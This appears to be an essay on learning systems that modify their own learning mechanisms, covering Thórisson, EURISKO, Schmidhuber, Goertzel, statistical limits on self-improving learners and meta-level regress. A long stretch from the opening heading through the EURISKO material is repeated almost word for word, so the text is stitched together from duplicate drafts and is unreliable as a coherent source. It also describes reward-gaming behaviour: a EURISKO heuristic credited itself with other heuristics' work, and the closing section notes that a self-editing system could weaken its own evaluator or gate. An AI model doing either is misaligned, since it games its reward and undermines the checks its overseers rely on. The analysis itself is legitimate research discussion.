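# Applying a General Learning Mechanism to the Learner Itself

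## What it means for a learner to learn about itself

A learning system changes its behaviour based on experience. Most such systems learn about something outside themselves, such as positions on a board or the layout of a building. In self-application, a learning mechanism works on the cognitive system it belongs to, which includes all the processes by which the system perceives, remembers, reasons, learns and chooses. The learning mechanism is one of those processes, so it is part of what it learns about. A general learner here means a system that can learn many tasks in many environments its designers did not foresee. Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, wrote in 2017 that a truly general learning mechanism "should be applicable to the system's own cognitive system".

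The meaning of Thórisson's claim depends on what "applicable" means. The claim can sound true by definition, since a system that can learn anything can presumably learn about itself. But a system might learn a few facts about its own habits and otherwise stay the same, or it might replace the procedure by which it learns. The claim therefore raises the question of how fundamental the changes can be, and what a system would need in order to make them without wrecking itself.

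### What a game-playing program can learn

Take a program that learns board games by playing against itself, starting with draughts.

A game-playing program can learn a fact, such as that a certain opening loses a piece by force, and look it up when the opening comes up again. It can also learn a skill, such as playing endgames well. Typically, the program scores positions with a formula and adjusts the formula's weights over thousands of games until the scores lead it to choose better moves.

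Learning how to learn can be seen only across several games. Suppose the program needed 50,000 practice games to get decent at draughts but only 1,000 for its fourth board game, because it had picked up habits that help with any new game, such as working out early which pieces matter. The procedure that adjusts its weights is still the one its programmers wrote. Rewriting the process that learns means changing that procedure. If the original procedure gives equal credit to every move in a won game, it rewards blunders that the opponent missed. A program that switched to crediting only the moves at which its chances of winning rose would have changed how all its later experience shapes its behaviour.

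Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved through play, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as self-improving, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. Researchers usually distinguish the object level, where processes do the task, from the meta level, where processes monitor or change those at the object level. Choosing a move is an object-level process, while revising the rule that assigns credit is a meta-level one.

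Ren and colleagues distinguish a software agent's meta-level skills from its other skills by what they act on when they run. Learning a routine for collecting wood in a game changes the agent, since it now stores the routine, but running the routine changes only the game world. Running a meta-level skill edits the agent's own instructions, memory, or tools. Because the agent stores that skill too, the skill can also edit itself.

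The line between ordinary learning and learning about oneself is not entirely firm. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Ben Goertzel imagines two systems that run the same ten cognitive processes. In one, the processes are the architecture; the other is a bare operating system for agents, into which its designers have loaded the processes as content. The same improvement to one process counts as self-programming in the first system and as ordinary learning in the second. The games program is ambiguous in the same way, because its rule for giving credit could be in the source code or in a table that the code consults, and it would play the same way.

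Goertzel's remedy is to make self-programming a matter of degree. For a feature $x$ of a system over a period $T$,

$$\text{self-programming}(x;T) = \text{amount of learning about}(x;T) \times \text{intelligence-criticality}(x;T)$$

where a feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Memorising an opening scores close to zero. Changing the credit rule scores high, wherever the rule happens to sit. The catch is that someone has to measure intelligence first, and Goertzel concedes that the formal definition he relies on is no practical test. He also leaves open whether a system needs special learning mechanisms for its critical parts or can use the ones it uses for everything else. OpenCog, the architecture he was working on, assumes the latter, which is more or less Thórisson's claim as an engineering decision.

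### Three levels of self-programming

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, classify self-change by depth. They start from a finite set $A$ of primitive actions, the operations that a system can execute directly. A program is a structure of such actions. Self-programming is a process that takes a set of actions and a goal and produces a program expected to reach the goal. The designers supply the principles for building programs, and the system works out the details at run time from its own experience. This definition excludes adjusting the weights in a scoring formula, because doing so does not combine actions into a program. A draughts program could therefore become world champion by adjusting weights alone, without self-programming.

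- **Level one:** the system writes new programs out of the primitives in $A$. The games program might have primitives for listing legal moves, looking one move ahead and counting pieces, and combine them into a routine that detects whether a move loses a piece.
- **Level two:** it also generates new primitives. That seems to clash with a fixed set $A$, but actions are always relative to a level of description (a "virtual machine"), and the execution of a whole program can count as one action. "Does this move lose a piece?" becomes a single step that any later routine can use.
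- **Level three:** it changes the principles by which it does all this. If it has been combining primitives at random and keeping whatever wins, it might switch to modifying its best existing routines. It may replace some or all of the programs that its designers gave it.

Thórisson and colleagues warn that each further level makes the system more flexible but less stable and harder to analyse. They say a self-programming system starts at a disadvantage to a conventional one because it has more ways to go wrong, and without strong principles to guide its changes it may well reach its goals more slowly. They still favour self-programming because a hand-built system is likely to fail once its environment drifts from the one its designers had in mind.

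This editorial offers no measurements, but the trade-off is plausible. In the games program, a bad routine makes the program lose some games, a bad primitive spoils every routine that calls it, and a bad principle for building routines spoils everything the program builds from then on, quite possibly including its attempts at repair.

However many levels there are, some program controls the changes at the top level, and nothing above it changes that program.

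### Turing's puzzle about changing rules

One might take this last point as an objection to the whole idea. Turing (1950) raised a version of it against learning machines in general. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes. Such rules hold for all time, so it is hard to see how they could change.

Turing agreed that the fundamental rules stay fixed, but replied that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel without explaining the comparison. Presumably he meant that Congress regularly passes and repeals statutes under constitutional procedures that stay fixed.

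A little notation helps. Let $r_t$ be everything changeable in the machine at time $t$, $x_t$ its input and $a_t$ its output. Then

$$(a_t,\ r_{t+1}) = F(r_t,\ x_t)$$

and $F$ never changes. In a program like Samuel's, $r$ holds things like the weights, and the learning procedure is part of $F$. In a program that rewrites its learning procedure, that procedure has moved into $r$, and $F$ has shrunk to something like the processor, which executes whatever instructions it finds. Turing's puzzle therefore rules out a machine in which everything changes, and sets hardly any limit on how much can move from $F$ into $r$. (The Constitution fits this too, since it contains a procedure for amending itself, and that procedure is open to amendment.)

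Turing also saw that a reasoning machine would need rules about which rule to apply next, such as dropping a slow method once a quicker one is known. He thought teachers might supply some of these rules and the machine could produce others by induction from experience. This amounts to a meta level, though Turing did not call it that.

### From Good's remarks to seed AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". This is recursive self-improvement, or self-modification that improves the ability to make further improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, calls Good's comments "informal remarks" in a talk (Schmidhuber (2017)), which seems fair because Good had no algorithm.

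Douglas Lenat, at Stanford, tried to build a learner that could learn about itself. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising concepts. It eventually stopped finding them, apparently because it could not find new heuristics for the new areas it opened up. Lenat therefore tried to have a program explore heuristics as it would any other field. He recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he had realised.

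The notation caused the trouble, because AM made new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so changing a useful mathematical definition often produced another useful one, but the same kinds of changes to a heuristic nearly always produced a useless one. Lenat eventually designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change in form would usually make a sensible change in meaning.

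In EURISKO, heuristics operate on concepts, and every heuristic is itself a concept, so Lenat saw no need to separate rules from rules about rules. The program nevertheless created a separate category of metarules as it ran, and kept it because a metarule usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Self-application takes longer per step, even with identical machinery, because testing a new heuristic may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts with it.

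EURISKO's results in mathematics were modest. After about 500 hours the program had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of these was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO did far better at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. It had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

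Lenat went through EURISKO's output about every twelve hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Ren and colleagues conclude in their survey that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user as judge, repeating a criticism that Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, made in 1987. Lenat's own account appears to support that conclusion.

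Each concept in Eurisko had a slot naming its creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every slot held Lenat's name at first, but over time more and more of them held the names of the heuristics that had produced the concepts. In a well-known story, retold in a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, one heuristic that Lenat had to weed out inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics. This improved its record and caused the program to use it more often, although it had improved nothing else.

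I find Lenat's remarks on the control code more telling than the tournament.

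## What it means for a learner to learn about itself

A learning system changes its behaviour based on experience. Most such systems learn about something outside themselves, such as positions on a board or the layout of a building. In self-application, a learning mechanism works on the cognitive system it belongs to, which includes all the processes by which the system perceives, remembers, reasons, learns and chooses. The learning mechanism is one of those processes, so it also learns about itself. Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, wrote in 2017 that a truly general learning mechanism "should be applicable to the system's own cognitive system". A general learner here means a system that can learn many tasks in many environments its designers did not foresee.

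Thórisson's claim that a general learning mechanism is applicable to the learner itself depends on what "applicable" means. The claim can sound true by definition, since a system that can learn anything can presumably learn about itself. But such a system might learn a few facts about its own habits and change nothing, or it might replace the procedure by which it learns. The claim raises the questions of how fundamental the changes can be and what a system would need to make them without wrecking itself.

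### What a game-playing program can learn

Take a program that learns board games by playing against itself, starting with draughts.

A game-playing program can learn a fact, for instance that a certain opening loses a piece by force, and look it up when the opening comes up again. It can also learn a skill, such as playing endgames well. Typically, the program scores positions with a formula and adjusts the formula's weights over thousands of games until the scores lead it to choose better moves.

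Learning how to learn shows up only across several different games. Suppose the program needed 50,000 practice games to get decent at draughts but needs only 1,000 by its fourth board game, because it has picked up habits that help with any new game, such as working out early which pieces matter. The procedure that adjusts its weights is still the one its programmers wrote. Rewriting the learning process means changing that procedure. If the original procedure gives equal credit to every move in a won game, it rewards blunders that the opponent missed. If the program switched to crediting only the moves where its chances of winning rose, it would change how all its later experience shapes its behaviour.

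Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved through play, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) does not count it as self-improving because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. The usual terms for this distinction are object level and meta level. Object-level processes, such as choosing a move, do the task. Meta-level processes, such as revising the rule that assigns credit, monitor or change the object-level ones.

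Ren and colleagues distinguish a software agent's meta-level skills from its other skills by what each skill changes when it runs. Learning a routine for collecting wood in a game changes the agent, which now stores the routine, but running the routine changes only the game world. Running a meta-level skill edits the agent's own instructions, memory, or tools. Because the agent also stores its meta-level skills, such a skill can edit itself.

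The line between self-programming and ordinary learning is not entirely firm, because it depends on what counts as the system's architecture. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, Ben Goertzel imagines two systems that run the same ten cognitive processes. In the first, the processes are the architecture. The second is a bare operating system for agents, and its designers have loaded the processes in as content. The same improvement to one process counts as self-programming in the first system and as ordinary learning in the second. The games program has the same ambiguity, because its rule for giving credit could sit in the source code or in a table that the code consults, without changing how the program plays.

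Goertzel's remedy is to make self-programming a matter of degree. For a feature $x$ of a system over a period $T$,

$$\text{self-programming}(x;T) = \text{amount of learning about}(x;T) \times \text{intelligence-criticality}(x;T)$$

where a feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Memorising an opening scores close to zero. Changing the credit rule scores high, wherever the rule happens to sit. The catch is that someone has to measure intelligence first, and Goertzel concedes that the formal definition he relies on is no practical test. He also leaves open whether a system needs special learning mechanisms for its critical parts or can use the ones it uses for everything else. OpenCog, the architecture he was working on, assumes the latter, which is more or less Thórisson's claim turned into an engineering decision.

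### Three levels of self-programming

Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, classify self-change by depth. They start from a finite set of primitive actions, which the system can execute directly. A program is a structure of such actions. Self-programming takes a set of actions and a goal and produces a program that should reach the goal. The designers supply the principles for building programs, and the system works out the details at run time from its own experience. This definition excludes adjusting the weights in a scoring formula, because that does not compose actions into a program. A draughts program that learned only by adjusting weights could therefore become world champion without self-programming.

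At level one the system writes new programs from the primitives in $A$. The games program might have primitives for listing legal moves, looking one move ahead and counting pieces. It could combine these into a routine that detects whether a move loses a piece.

At level two it also generates new primitives. This is compatible with a fixed set $A$ because the editorial defines actions relative to a level of description (a "virtual machine"), and executing a whole program can count as one action. For example, checking whether a move loses a piece becomes a single step that any later routine can use.

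At level three, the system can also change the principles by which it does all this. If it has been combining primitives at random and keeping the combinations that win, it might switch to modifying its best routines. It may replace some or all of the programs its designers gave it.

Thórisson and colleagues warn that each further level makes the system more flexible, less stable and harder to analyse. They argue that a self-programming system starts out worse off than a conventional one because it has more ways to go wrong. Without strong principles to guide its changes, they add, it may well reach its goals more slowly. They still want self-programming because a hand-built system is likely to fail once its environment no longer matches the one its designers had in mind.

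They offer no measurements, but the trade-off is plausible. In the games program, a bad routine makes the program lose some games, a bad primitive spoils every routine that calls it, and a bad principle for building routines spoils everything the program builds from then on, quite possibly including its attempts at repair.

However many levels there are, some program controls the changes at the top level, and no higher level changes that program.

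### Turing's puzzle about changing rules

One might take this last point as an objection to the whole idea. Turing (1950) considered a version of this objection that would apply to any learning machine. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes. Such rules hold for all time, so how can they change?

Turing agreed that the fundamental rules stay fixed, but replied that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel without explaining it. Presumably he meant that Congress regularly passes and repeals statutes without changing the constitutional procedures for doing so.

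A little notation helps. Let $r_t$ be everything changeable in the machine at time $t$, $x_t$ its input and $a_t$ its output. Then

$$(a_t,\ r_{t+1}) = F(r_t,\ x_t)$$

and $F$ never changes. In a program like Samuel's, $r$ holds things like the weights, and the learning procedure is part of $F$. In a program that rewrites its learning procedure, that procedure has moved into $r$, and $F$ has shrunk to something like the processor, which executes whatever instructions it finds. The puzzle therefore rules out a machine in which everything changes, and sets hardly any limit on how much can move from $F$ into $r$. (The Constitution fits this too, since it contains a procedure for amending itself, and that procedure is open to amendment.)

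Turing also saw that a reasoning machine would need rules about which rule to apply next, such as dropping a slow method after finding a quicker one. He thought teachers might supply some of these rules and the machine could produce others by induction, which amounts to a meta level, though he did not call it that.

### From Good's remarks to seed AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". This process is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning self-modification that improves the ability to make further improvements. Schmidhuber (2017), a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, describes Good's remarks as informal, which seems fair because Good had no algorithm.

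Douglas Lenat, at Stanford, tried to build a learner of this kind. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising concepts. It eventually stopped making useful discoveries, apparently because it could not find new heuristics for the new areas it opened up. Treating heuristics as another field for the program to explore looked like a simple remedy, but Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that it was much harder than he had realised.

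The problem was the notation. AM created new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, changing a useful mathematical definition often produced another useful one, but the same changes to a heuristic nearly always produced junk. Lenat eventually designed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a small change in form would usually make a sensible change in meaning.

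In EURISKO, heuristics operate on concepts, and every heuristic is itself a concept. Lenat therefore saw no need to separate rules from rules about rules. The program still set up a separate category of metarules, and kept it because a metarule usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Self-application takes longer per step even when the machinery is identical, because testing a new heuristic may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts with it.

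EURISKO had modest results in mathematics. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. It found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did far better at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. It had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew with 100.

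Lenat credited about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the program's output, weeding out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. In their survey, Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, repeat a criticism he made in 1987 and conclude that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user's judgment. Lenat's own account suggests they are right.

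Lenat also had to watch for heuristics that received credit they had not earned. Each concept in Eurisko had a slot naming its creator. At first every slot held Lenat's name, but over time, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, more and more of them held the names of the heuristics that had produced the concepts. As retold in a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which caused the program to use it more often even though only its record had improved.

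EURISKO's control code is more informative than the tournament. The main loop, which picked a task, ran the relevant rules and reviewed the outcome, was stored in the same format as everything else, originally so that the program could modify it. According to Lenat, that "has always resulted in bugs". The explicit description was still useful, because the program could inspect it to explain what it was doing and detect when it was in danger of looping forever.

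EURISKO helped inspire Schmidhuber's *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Schmidhuber proposed that a system that can learn how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. One of his designs applies genetic programming, which breeds programs by varying them and keeping the fitter ones, to itself, so that the procedure for breeding programs is also bred, as is the procedure that breeds it, and so on. In his 2017 talk, Schmidhuber calls the thesis the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. That may be true of the design, but according to the thesis abstract, the experiments showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and the computers of the day were far too weak to make them likely. His later Gödel machine, a related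 theoretical construction, changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

This history also includes seed AI, the plan of building a small starting system and letting it grow into a capable one. The idea goes back to Turing, who proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. In his plan, a human experimenter would try one child machine after another and judge which learned best. In seed AI, the machine does most of that work itself. Thórisson and colleagues expected a successful system of this type to contain several hundred times more code written by itself than by its designers. Thórisson's group later built AERA, which starts from such a seed.

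### Four requirements

Schmidhuber's thesis set two conditions for turning a system's strategies on themselves: a representation through which the system can inspect and manipulate all its relevant parts, and some pressure that forces it to organise itself in a way that makes sense in its environment. The first condition has two parts, as EURISKO's control code shows. The system needs a description of itself, and it needs a way to change the parts described, usually without breaking itself. The pressure has to come from an evaluator, whatever decides whether the system keeps a change. The evaluator might be a proof, a reward record, a benchmark or a person who reads the system's printouts every morning.

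The fourth requirement is stability. Something has to keep the system's goals and its ability to learn intact while the rest of it changes. Thórisson wants machines to reprogram themselves, but he wrote in 2017 that some basic principles of operation need protection from that reprogramming, or the system's development would be completely unpredictable.

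## The argument from generality to self-application

Thórisson's claim came from his 2017 argument that programmers cannot build a general intelligence by hand, the way they build other software. Engineers who build a vacuum-cleaning robot work out in advance what rooms and floors it will clean, then choose its inputs and write rules to suit. If the robot encounters something outside that range, the engineers have to redesign it. A machine that is meant to cope without engineers has to do that redesigning itself.

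Thórisson does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. A general learner must handle tasks and environments that its designers did not foresee.
2. Any fixed learning mechanism suits only some range of environments.
3. The learner's cognitive system is something the learner can observe and model, like other things in its world.
4. So a general learning mechanism should apply to the cognitive system it belongs to.

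He also argues that a system using only the control methods its designers supplied would probably do its job better after tailoring those methods to the job, and that the tailored methods might make possible new ways of reaching the same goal. He thinks that developing new learning methods could improve a system's learning by orders of magnitude, though he has no measurements to support this estimate.

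A general learner must, almost by definition, handle the unforeseen, so this requirement is hard to dispute. But learners can meet it to different degrees. Thórisson himself describes a range from learners that manage a fraction of one task to learners that manage many tasks in many environments, and no finite system will handle everything.

### Designing a learner as a human task

People currently do the redesigning that Thórisson wants to move into the machine. Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, built a separate argument on that fact. He was replying to David Silver and colleagues, who had conjectured that sufficiently powerful reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from rewards, could arrive at general intelligence. Alexander points out that designing such agents is intellectual work. General intelligence should include whatever people can do,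 even if they need a large team and a supercomputer. So if reinforcement learning leads to general intelligence, a reinforcement-learning agent must be able to learn to design reinforcement-learning agents.

An agent designs another agent by writing code, just as it would write a poem by writing words. Training changes an agent, but Alexander does not count this as the agent designing a new one, since a person changed by reading a book has not designed a human being either.

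This leaves anyone who defends the conjecture one skill at a time with an endless list of things to show. Once they show that an agent can learn chess, they must show that an agent can design an agent that learns chess, then that an agent can design the designer, and so on. Alexander therefore looked for an environment that would reward good design in general. The environment picks a random number $k$ and has a parent agent spend $k$ keystrokes writing a child agent, along with a proof that the child is an agent and will not get stuck in an infinite loop. The parent's reward is the child's score on some measure $f$ of how good agents are. Setting the number of keystrokes stops the parent from writing one trivial child after another. Otherwise, if a child that scores 1 takes ten keystrokes and a child that scores 2 takes a hundred, the parent would get five times as much reward per keystroke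 from the trivial child.

The difficulty is finding $f$. The best-known candidate, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, is not computable. Computable approximations exist, and Alexander suggests trying them, though he doubts the results would be dramatic. He also notes that an agent with a high average score across environments might still be bad at this one.

His argument works if a general learner has to match people at everything. Someone who asks only for a system that copes with many unforeseen tasks can reject that requirement. Even if the requirement is accepted, the argument doesn't establish self-application, because the parent writes a child and stays unchanged, as human engineers do. The agent would still have to apply its design skill to its own code, or design a successor and hand over to it.

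### Does every fixed mechanism have a limited range?

Thórisson's argument depends heavily on the claim that any fixed learning mechanism suits only some environments. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) defend this claim in detail for agents built on language models. They argue that a learning loop that people design and then leave unchanged tends to fail in two situations.

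A learning mechanism that works well can become less effective when the domain changes or when the learner itself changes. STaR, for example, fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning whenever the reasoning ends in the right answer. This suits problems with known answers, but there is little reason to expect it to work for fine motor skills. Even within one domain, a model that trains on answers it has checked itself gains less and less once its ability to produce answers exceeds its ability to check them.

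Liu and van der Schaar's evidence for letting agents run their own learning is weaker. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, picks its own next task and stores each new skill as a Python function. It outperformed versions that followed other curricula, including one written by an expert. But Voyager chose only what to learn and never changed how it learned, so its success is not evidence for changing the learning mechanism. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary, and they found few if any systems that revised their own way of learning.

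These cases show that particular fixed mechanisms have limits, but Thórisson needs the claim to hold for all fixed mechanisms. An awkward objection is that every self-changing learner could itself be written as a fixed procedure, because, as Turing pointed out, the fundamental rules behind its changes stay fixed. For example, if the draughts program rewrites its credit rule after 1,000 games, a programmer could have written one fixed procedure that switches rules at game 1,000.

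The usual mathematics builds this in. Alexander defines an agent as a function

$$\pi : \text{history of observations, rewards and actions} \to \text{next action}$$

and on this definition no agent ever changes. An agent that rewrites its code and an agent that never does are the same agent if they act alike in every history. For the same reason, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, treat a learner that switches between update rules as a single learning procedure.

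*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models self-modification explicitly. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow next. The model assumes that the modifications themselves affect neither the world's behaviour nor the agent's utility. Under that assumption, an agent that never modifies itself but takes the same actions in the world does exactly as well.

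So in principle a fixed learner can cover any range that a self-changing one can. It could store a table with a response to every possible history. But with one binary observation per step, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sequences of observations after 100 steps, and someone would have to foresee them all to fill in the table beforehand. It could instead follow one very general rule with unlimited computing power, as the theoretical agent AIXI does. Or it could keep a description of a learning procedure in memory, follow it, and edit it as experience comes in. This last option is self-application with the changeable part stored as data, as in Goertzel's bare operating system for agents.

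The objection therefore defeats the claim about all fixed mechanisms, but the claim looks sound when restricted to learners with limited resources. A learner that cannot try everything has to favour some possibilities, and whatever it favours will suit some environments better than others. Thórisson and colleagues treat resources as one of the most important questions for a self-programming system, since a late solution may be as useless as a wrong one.

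Even then, a changeable mechanism helps only if the learner changes it at the right times. Thórisson notes that the system must classify its situation well enough to choose a suitable mechanism and recognise when to switch back. A learner that often misreads its situation could do worse than one that sticks to a mediocre method.

### Learning about oneself without rewriting oneself

A program can read its own code as data, but that does not mean it can understand the code well enough to model its own cognitive system. A learner might master every board game and still be unable to interpret a neural network's weights, including its own. Thórisson and colleagues want systems built from small, simple parts because coarser components hide more complicated structure from a system trying to model itself. Whether a learner can learn about itself depends on how its designers built it, and success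 with other subjects does not guarantee that it can.

Alexander suggests that there is also a logical limit. Suppose an agent with source code $k$ is instructed to act differently from the way an agent with code $k$ would act. It cannot comply, since whatever it does is what $k$ does. Now suppose it knew both that its code was $k$ and that $k$ always finishes and produces an action. It could then run $k$, see the result and do something else, which is impossible. Alexander concludes that the agent cannot know both facts. He presents this as informal speculation, and it seems to leave plenty of room for self-study, since the agent could still hold a full copy of its code and learn a lot from it, as long as it could not also be certain that the code always finishes.

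Suppose a learner does come to know itself well. The draughts program might review its old games and find that its predictions are badly overconfident in endgames with several kings. It could then steer towards simpler positions, or spend longer thinking about the complicated ones. Its play would improve, but its learning mechanism would stay the same.

Thórisson and colleagues offer a good argument for this kind of self-knowledge. A system that sets its own sub-goals has to know what it can do, or it will set sub-goals it cannot reach. That is a reason for a system to have a self-model, and it can have one without rewriting itself.

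A program can also rewrite itself without self-knowledge. It might change random lines of its own code and keep the versions that win more games, without any description of what those lines do. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) accordingly distinguishes how much of itself a self-modifying system can change from how much access it has to its own workings.

The word "applicable" in Thórisson's claim could mean that a general mechanism can learn about the cognitive system or that it can improve it. His premises support the first reading, but improving the system also requires a means of changing it and an evaluator. A psychologist, for example, can know a great deal about memory without being able to alter how neurons store it. Thórisson partly grants this, saying that transparent workings are one necessary condition for a system to reprogram itself, and that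 the system must also control the processes needed to make use of that transparency.

### Higher upper bounds and finite data

Schaul, of Google DeepMind, argues for making more of a learner changeable because its fixed parts cap the performance it can eventually reach. Making one of those parts changeable can raise the cap but not lower it, because the learner could always set the part back to its old value.

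In symbols, let $\theta$ stand for the parts that learning already changes, $\phi$ for a frozen part with current value $\phi_0$, and $J$ for performance. Then

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi} J(\theta,\phi)\ \geq\ \max_{\theta} J(\theta,\phi_0)$$

because the search on the left includes everything in the search on the right. The inequality is beyond dispute, but it concerns the best setting that exists. A learner ends up with whatever setting its own search finds, using the data it has. Schaul acknowledges this with a caveat that learning dynamics could get in the way.

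Wang and colleagues, at Columbia University, show how much that caveat can matter. They start from a basic guarantee in statistical learning theory, that a learner given enough examples will probably come close to the best rule in its family of rules, whatever the source of the examples. The guarantee holds only if the family has limited capacity. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

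For a learner that changes itself, the relevant family of rules is larger than the one it starts with. Wang and colleagues pool every rule the learner could reach by changing itself, given its criterion for accepting changes. They prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if this pooled family has a finite VC dimension.

They illustrate the problem with a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ has $d+1$ adjustable coefficients, and the family of such classifiers has VC dimension $d+1$. Given 20 different points, a polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce any labelling of them, even one produced by flipping a coin. Suppose the learner raises the degree by one whenever this improves the fit to its data. Each step improves the fit and none lowers Schaul's upper bound, but the learner may end up with a rule that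 fits noise.

The guarantee weakens gradually as capacity grows. With capacity $K$ and $m$ examples, the learner's error exceeds the best available by at most roughly $\sqrt{K/m}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.1 for a capacity of 100 and 1 for a capacity of 10,000. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The theorem shows that a learner can raise its upper bound at every step while losing any assurance of getting near it. It does not prove that open-ended self-change ruins a learner. It concerns the worst case, and very large neural networks often generalise well where classical capacity bounds give no guarantee. It also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, unlike the situation Thórisson has in mind.

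If the draughts program rewrites only its credit rule, it may end up with a different scoring formula, but the set of formulas it can express stays the same. Adding new features to the formula enlarges that set. According to Wang and colleagues, changing only the update rule doesn't change the learner's capacity, though the learner can still overfit its choice of update rule to a small amount of evidence.

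*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human correction. Human feedback is also finite, so a learner whose self-edits expand its capacity without limit may eventually stop generalising from the corrections it receives.

Wang and colleagues propose two gates for any change. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must stay inside a family whose capacity is capped to suit the amount of data. If the gates guarantee that each change lowers error by at least one percentage point, a learner that starts at 30% error, in a family whose best rule has 10% error, can make at most 20 changes. The drawback is that the capacity cap is fixed, and by Schaul's argument the learner should be able to change such parts too.

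### The regress of meta levels

A different argument against fixed learning mechanisms concerns the part of the system that makes the improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that most self-improving systems have a fixed meta agent that modifies a base system, so the base system can improve only within the limits of the meta agent's design. Adding a meta-meta agent to improve the meta agent moves the problem up a level, as does each further level. They instead combine the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into a single program that can edit every part of itself.

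Whether a fixed meta level caps improvement depends on what it can produce. A tuner that adjusts ten numerical settings cannot add an eleventh, but a meta agent that can write arbitrary code has no such limit. Even a fixed procedure that tries all programs in order of length would eventually reach any given program, though the search could take longer than the age of the universe. When a meta level can produce any program, its fixed design limits how quickly it finds good changes, but not which changes it can make.

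Zhang and colleagues' complaint about an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is mostly practical in this way. That system edits its own code, but a fixed, handwritten step decides what it should try to improve. This works fairly well for a coding agent, because getting better at coding also makes it better at editing itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at editing itself as a result.

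Merging the levels still leaves some parts fixed. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the foundation model, the set of tasks, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which version to modify next all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Schaul says in a footnote that some parts always remain frozen, even if they are only the computer's basic operations or the laws of physics.

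Some of these fixed parts are harmless, such as a general-purpose programming language, which can express any computable function. A fixed evaluator is a bigger restriction because it determines which versions the system keeps. If a benchmark cannot detect an improvement, the system has no basis for keeping it, however freely it can edit its code.

Making the evaluator editable would remove that restriction, but the system could then make its changes look better by lowering the standard. Wang and colleagues encounter the same problem with their gates, since an agent that can modify a gate may gain by weakening it. The gate therefore needs protection, and so does whatever protects it. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every change to the gate to preserve the capacity limit, but they acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem.

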